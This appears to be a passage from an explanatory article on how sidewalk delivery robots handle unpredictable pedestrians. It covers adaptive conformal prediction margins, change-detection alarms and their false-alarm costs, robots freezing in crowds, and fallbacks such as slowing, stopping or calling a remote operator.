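share of misses = α + (r_end − r_start) / (γ × T)

If the radius ends no more than 1 metre from where it started, the miss rate after 400 updates, or 100 seconds, is within 5 percentage points of the target. After twelve updates, or 3 seconds, the same formula allows every forecast to miss. A robot moving at 6 km/h and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.3 metres per second close a 10-metre gap in about 3.4 seconds, so most encounters end long before the average miss rate is guaranteed to be near the target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over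 the stream of data.

The man with the glove is a harder case than the zigzagging child. Suppose he reverses instantly at 1.3 metres per second and the robot uses a constant-velocity model that calculates his velocity from his last two positions. One quarter-second forecast is wrong by 0.65 metres, and the next is right again. That single error widens the circle around him by 0.045 metres, but only after the robot needed the extra room. Yao and colleagues also keep a separate radius for each person, so the error does not widen the circle around the next person who turns back.

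### Running several step sizes at once

A larger step size makes the radius adapt faster but also fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several step sizes in parallel, and Yao and colleagues use three.

| Step size | Added by a miss | Removed by a hit | Added by twelve misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.045 m | 0.005 m | 0.54 m |
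| 0.10 m | 0.090 m | 0.010 m | 1.08 m |
| 0.20 m | 0.180 m | 0.020 m | 2.16 m |

After each update, the software scores how well each version's radius matched the actual error and gives more weight to the versions that did well recently. When someone starts to move erratically, the version with the largest step soon scores best and gets the most weight. Every version keeps a small minimum weight, so the software can quickly return to any of them.

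This shortens the delay but does not remove it, since even with the largest step, the circle grows only after a miss. Gibbs and Candès also discuss other researchers' objection that such a rule may reach its target by making some circles too large to make up for others that were too small. In the extreme, a robot that drew an enormous circle nine times out of ten and no circle the tenth time would also miss 10% of the time. Gibbs and Candès found no sign of such swings in their newer method, but they tested it on share prices and COVID-19 case counts.

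Li and colleagues tested the method on the crossing flow in their simulator. The table shows how often people were inside the predicted area a quarter of a second later, against a target of 90%. The circles use the method of Yao and colleagues, and the ellipses are Li and colleagues' own.

| Time since the start | Inside the circle | Average area of circle | Inside the ellipse | Average area of ellipse |
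|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 88.0% | 0.10 m² | 88.4% | 0.09 m² |
| 10 seconds | 52.3% | 1.07 m² | 74.0% | 0.56 m² |
| 20 seconds | 91.4% | 2.06 m² | 89.7% | 0.45 m² |

At ten seconds, almost half the people were outside their circles, even though the average circle had grown to ten times its earlier area. The ellipses contained more of the people and covered less area.

The recovery by 20 seconds may partly reflect which runs lasted that long. Successful runs took 17 to 19 seconds on average and others ended early in a collision, so the last row probably describes a minority of runs in which the hardest part of the crossing was over. Li and colleagues cap the radius at 1 metre so that the robot can still move, and they acknowledge that the 90% target is not guaranteed when the cap applies.

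### Adding up evidence of a change

An adaptive radius responds to every miss. Change detection instead asks whether a run of errors is large enough to show that conditions have changed, and then sounds an alarm. The classic method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ln(g(e) / f(e)))

Here e is the latest prediction error, f(e) is how likely an error of that size is in familiar conditions, and g(e) is how likely it is in unfamiliar ones. Large errors raise the total and small ones lower it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

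Suppose that errors vary around 0.3 metres in familiar conditions and around 0.7 metres in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in both. Each error then adds 10 × (e − 0.5) to the total. With a threshold of 6, seven invented errors would produce this record:

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (m) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
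| Change | −2 | +4 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +3 | +2 |
| Total | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The single large error in the second forecast does not trigger the alarm, but three moderately large ones in a row do.

Guo and Su found in recordings from highways and city streets that a single threshold works badly when ordinary errors have two levels. A busy junction produces larger errors than a quiet road even when nothing unusual is happening. Their 2025 method estimates which level applies at each step and adjusts the threshold to match. It took an average of 8.2 steps to detect a change when it was given information in advance about what unfamiliar errors look like, and 12.4 steps without that information, which would not be available for behaviour nobody has seen.

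At four updates a second, those delays would be about 2 and 3 seconds, during which a robot travelling at 6 km/h covers 3.4 and 5.2 metres. A monitor this slow could detect that a school has let out or a parade has begun, but the man with the glove would be gone before it reacted.

Guo and Su's newer method, presented in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), no longer requires guessing what unfamiliar errors look like. It groups errors into blocks of 50 and compares the pattern in each block with a reference pattern from the predictor's training data. It looks at consecutive pairs of errors, so it can detect changes in how errors follow one another as well as in their size. It then subtracts a small allowance for normal variation from the difference and adds the rest to a running total. At similar false-alarm levels, it cut the detection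 delay by 15% to 35% compared with the best earlier method.

### The price of a fast alarm

A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. For their newer method, Guo and Su prove that the limit on the delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the minimum average time between false alarms grows exponentially. Waiting slightly longer can therefore prevent many false alarms, but a robot close to a person may not have time to wait.

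In their tests, a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar cases also flagged 24% of familiar cases on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% on dense streets in Beijing. If one case in 1,000 were unfamiliar, the robot would have roughly 250 to 400 false alarms for every correct alarm. A robot that stopped at every alarm would be useless, and its stops would cause other problems.

The false-alarm figures in the 2025 paper are harder to interpret. Guo and Su define the rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, so their rate of about 0.035 would mean a false alarm every 29 steps on average. In a separate experiment on synthetic sequences, the average was over 2,000 steps with a similar delay. Having the robot stop at every alarm would be impractical at the first rate but might be tolerable at the second.

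All these results come from driving data, and the unfamiliar behaviour is artificial. Guo and Su altered recorded paths from a known moment onwards to make the predictor fail. In the 2026 study, they shifted positions by about half a metre on average and never by more than 1 metre. Knowing when the changes began let them measure the detection delay precisely, and the small shifts are a demanding test of subtle changes, but they poorly represent behaviour such as children circling a robot. Areas with many pedestrians were among the hardest road scenes they analysed, because the low and high error levels were close together and errors varied widely within each. Errors in those areas also switched between the two levels more often than in any other scene, and sidewalks could be even harder.

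### Slowing down and keeping further away

Since most alarms will be false, the robot's first response should do little harm when nothing is wrong. Slowing down is the best option. A robot that slows from 6 to 3 km/h can stop in about 0.4 metres instead of 1.2, and people nearby can see that it is moving cautiously. The lower speed also gives the predictor more time to update its predictions.

Widening the margin around people keeps the robot further from anyone who moves unexpectedly, but it lengthens the route and can push the robot into someone else's path. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, the strictest of five caution settings led to collisions in 2.8% of runs, compared with 6.2% for the loosest, but the average trip took 18.5 seconds instead of 13.0.

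The experiment also shows that a robot needs more than a measure of its own uncertainty. In the crowd where some people rushed, giving the robot the safety radii as an extra input reduced the share of runs with collisions only from 25.8% to 23.0%. Training it with a penalty for entering the areas around people lowered this to 12.75%. Some of that improvement may have come from the penalty also covering a fixed zone of 0.25 metres around people's current positions.

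### The freezing robot problem

As margins grow, the free space between people shrinks. If two people, each with a body radius of 0.3 metres, stand with their centres 3 metres apart, a robot 0.6 metres wide can pass between them with a margin of up to 0.9 metres on each side. If the margin starts at 0.5 metres and twelve misses add 0.54, it reaches 1.04 metres and the robot can no longer pass. In a crowd, every gap may close at once, and the robot stands still because it can find no path that counts as safe. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

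A robot can freeze in a crowd even when it has exact information about where people are. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated a robot among 11 to 21 people in a 3-by-3-metre space. A rule-based planner that received everyone's exact position and velocity still froze more often as the crowd grew. Their robot, which had learned to navigate by trial and error with up to 16 people, was nearly stationary less than 1% of the time.

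That robot was not safe in the densest crowd, though. It reached its goal in over 99% of runs, but it hit somebody in roughly one run in eight. It reached the goal without touching anyone in 86.4% of runs, compared with 74.8% for the rule-based planner. At more than two people per square metre, stopping altogether may be the sensible choice for a delivery robot.

*HiCrowd* (2026) instead has the robot look for a group of people going the same way and follow them. This reduced freezing in tests on the ETH and UCY recordings and on synthetic crowds. The method depends on finding such a group, and the robot has to keep enough distance to cope if someone in the group turns back.

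### Stopping in the wrong place

Stopping is safe only if nobody needs the space where the robot stops. The scooter user in West Hollywood and the student at the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh both needed the space where a robot had stopped.

Stopping for a false alarm is especially dangerous in a bike lane because cyclists move fast. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h who takes one second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs almost 11 metres to stop. A robot that halts halfway across the lane could therefore cause a crash that it would have avoided by carrying on.

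The right response therefore depends on where the robot is. If the alarm sounds before the robot enters a crosswalk or bike lane, it can wait at the side, clear of the ramp. If it is already in one and the way ahead is clear, it should usually finish crossing. This requires knowing which places the robot must not block, which a monitor of prediction errors cannot determine.

### Calling for help, and how often

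A remote operator can interpret a situation that the software cannot, for example by recognising that a family is inspecting the robot and will soon leave. But the operator needs several seconds to understand the scene from the video, and in three seconds a robot at 6 km/h travels 5 metres. Remote help is therefore useful once the robot has slowed or stopped, but too slow to prevent most collisions.

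Help from a human operator also depends on calls being spread out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each robot asks for help once every two hours and each call takes three minutes. One operator could look after 20 robots and be busy only half the time. But if a school lets out and five robots call at once, the last waits 12 minutes for help, possibly in the middle of the crowd that caused the problem.

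There is much less evidence about fallbacks than about alarms. In both of their papers, Guo and Su leave the link between an alarm and a safe response to future work. Yao and colleagues plan to measure how often a person has to intervene but have not yet reported a figure. The nearest measure is how often a cautious simulated robot ran out of time. With Yao and colleagues' method, this happened in 0.13% of runs in the familiar crowd and, when Li and colleagues tested it, in 2.56% of runs in the crossing flow. Neither figure includes brief stops that got in someone's way. None of these studies shows how often a robot on a real sidewalk needs a fallback or how often the fallback works.

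### Can caution replace data?

An adaptive radius, like a simple rule that slows the robot near anyone, works without the robot having to recognise the behaviour. It grows in the same way for a child who zigzags and for someone who propels a wheelchair backwards. This is an advantage over collecting examples of each, particularly for behaviour that lasts long enough for the robot to adjust.

But the monitor works only for people the robot has detected. If the detector never finds a crouching man, the monitor has no forecast to compare with his position, so its running total of errors stays low while the robot drives towards him. Yao and colleagues list missed detections as a limitation of their system. On their real robot, the tracker also discarded anyone detected in 90% or less of the frames since they first appeared. This filters out false detections, but it could also remove a real person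 whom the detector keeps losing, who may well be moving in an unusual way or wearing unusual clothes.

The monitor's settings also come from known data. Guo and Su build their reference pattern from the data that trained the predictor and set their allowance to the average variation in familiar blocks. Predictors usually make smaller errors on their training data than on new data, so an ordinary street might look unfamiliar from the start. An operator could recalibrate the monitor on that street, but a week of local recordings might contain dangerous behaviour, which the monitor would then treat as normal. Yao and colleagues chose starting radii of 0.1 to 0.5 metres, depending on how far ahead the forecast extends. These radii determine how much room the robot gives people when they first appear.

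In the system by Yao and colleagues, a network trained among simulated people controls how the robot moves, given the radii. A radius much larger than any in training could be out of distribution for that network. The simple slowing rule would avoid this problem, but it would delay the robot more in ordinary crowds.

Responding cautiously to unfamiliar behaviour can reduce the number of behaviours a robot's dataset has to cover, but developers still need varied data to train the detector, calibrate the alarm and learn where stopping is dangerous. Alarms can help them collect this data by marking recordings worth checking. People the detector misses trigger no alarm, so developers would have to look for them in other ways, such as by reviewing randomly chosen footage.
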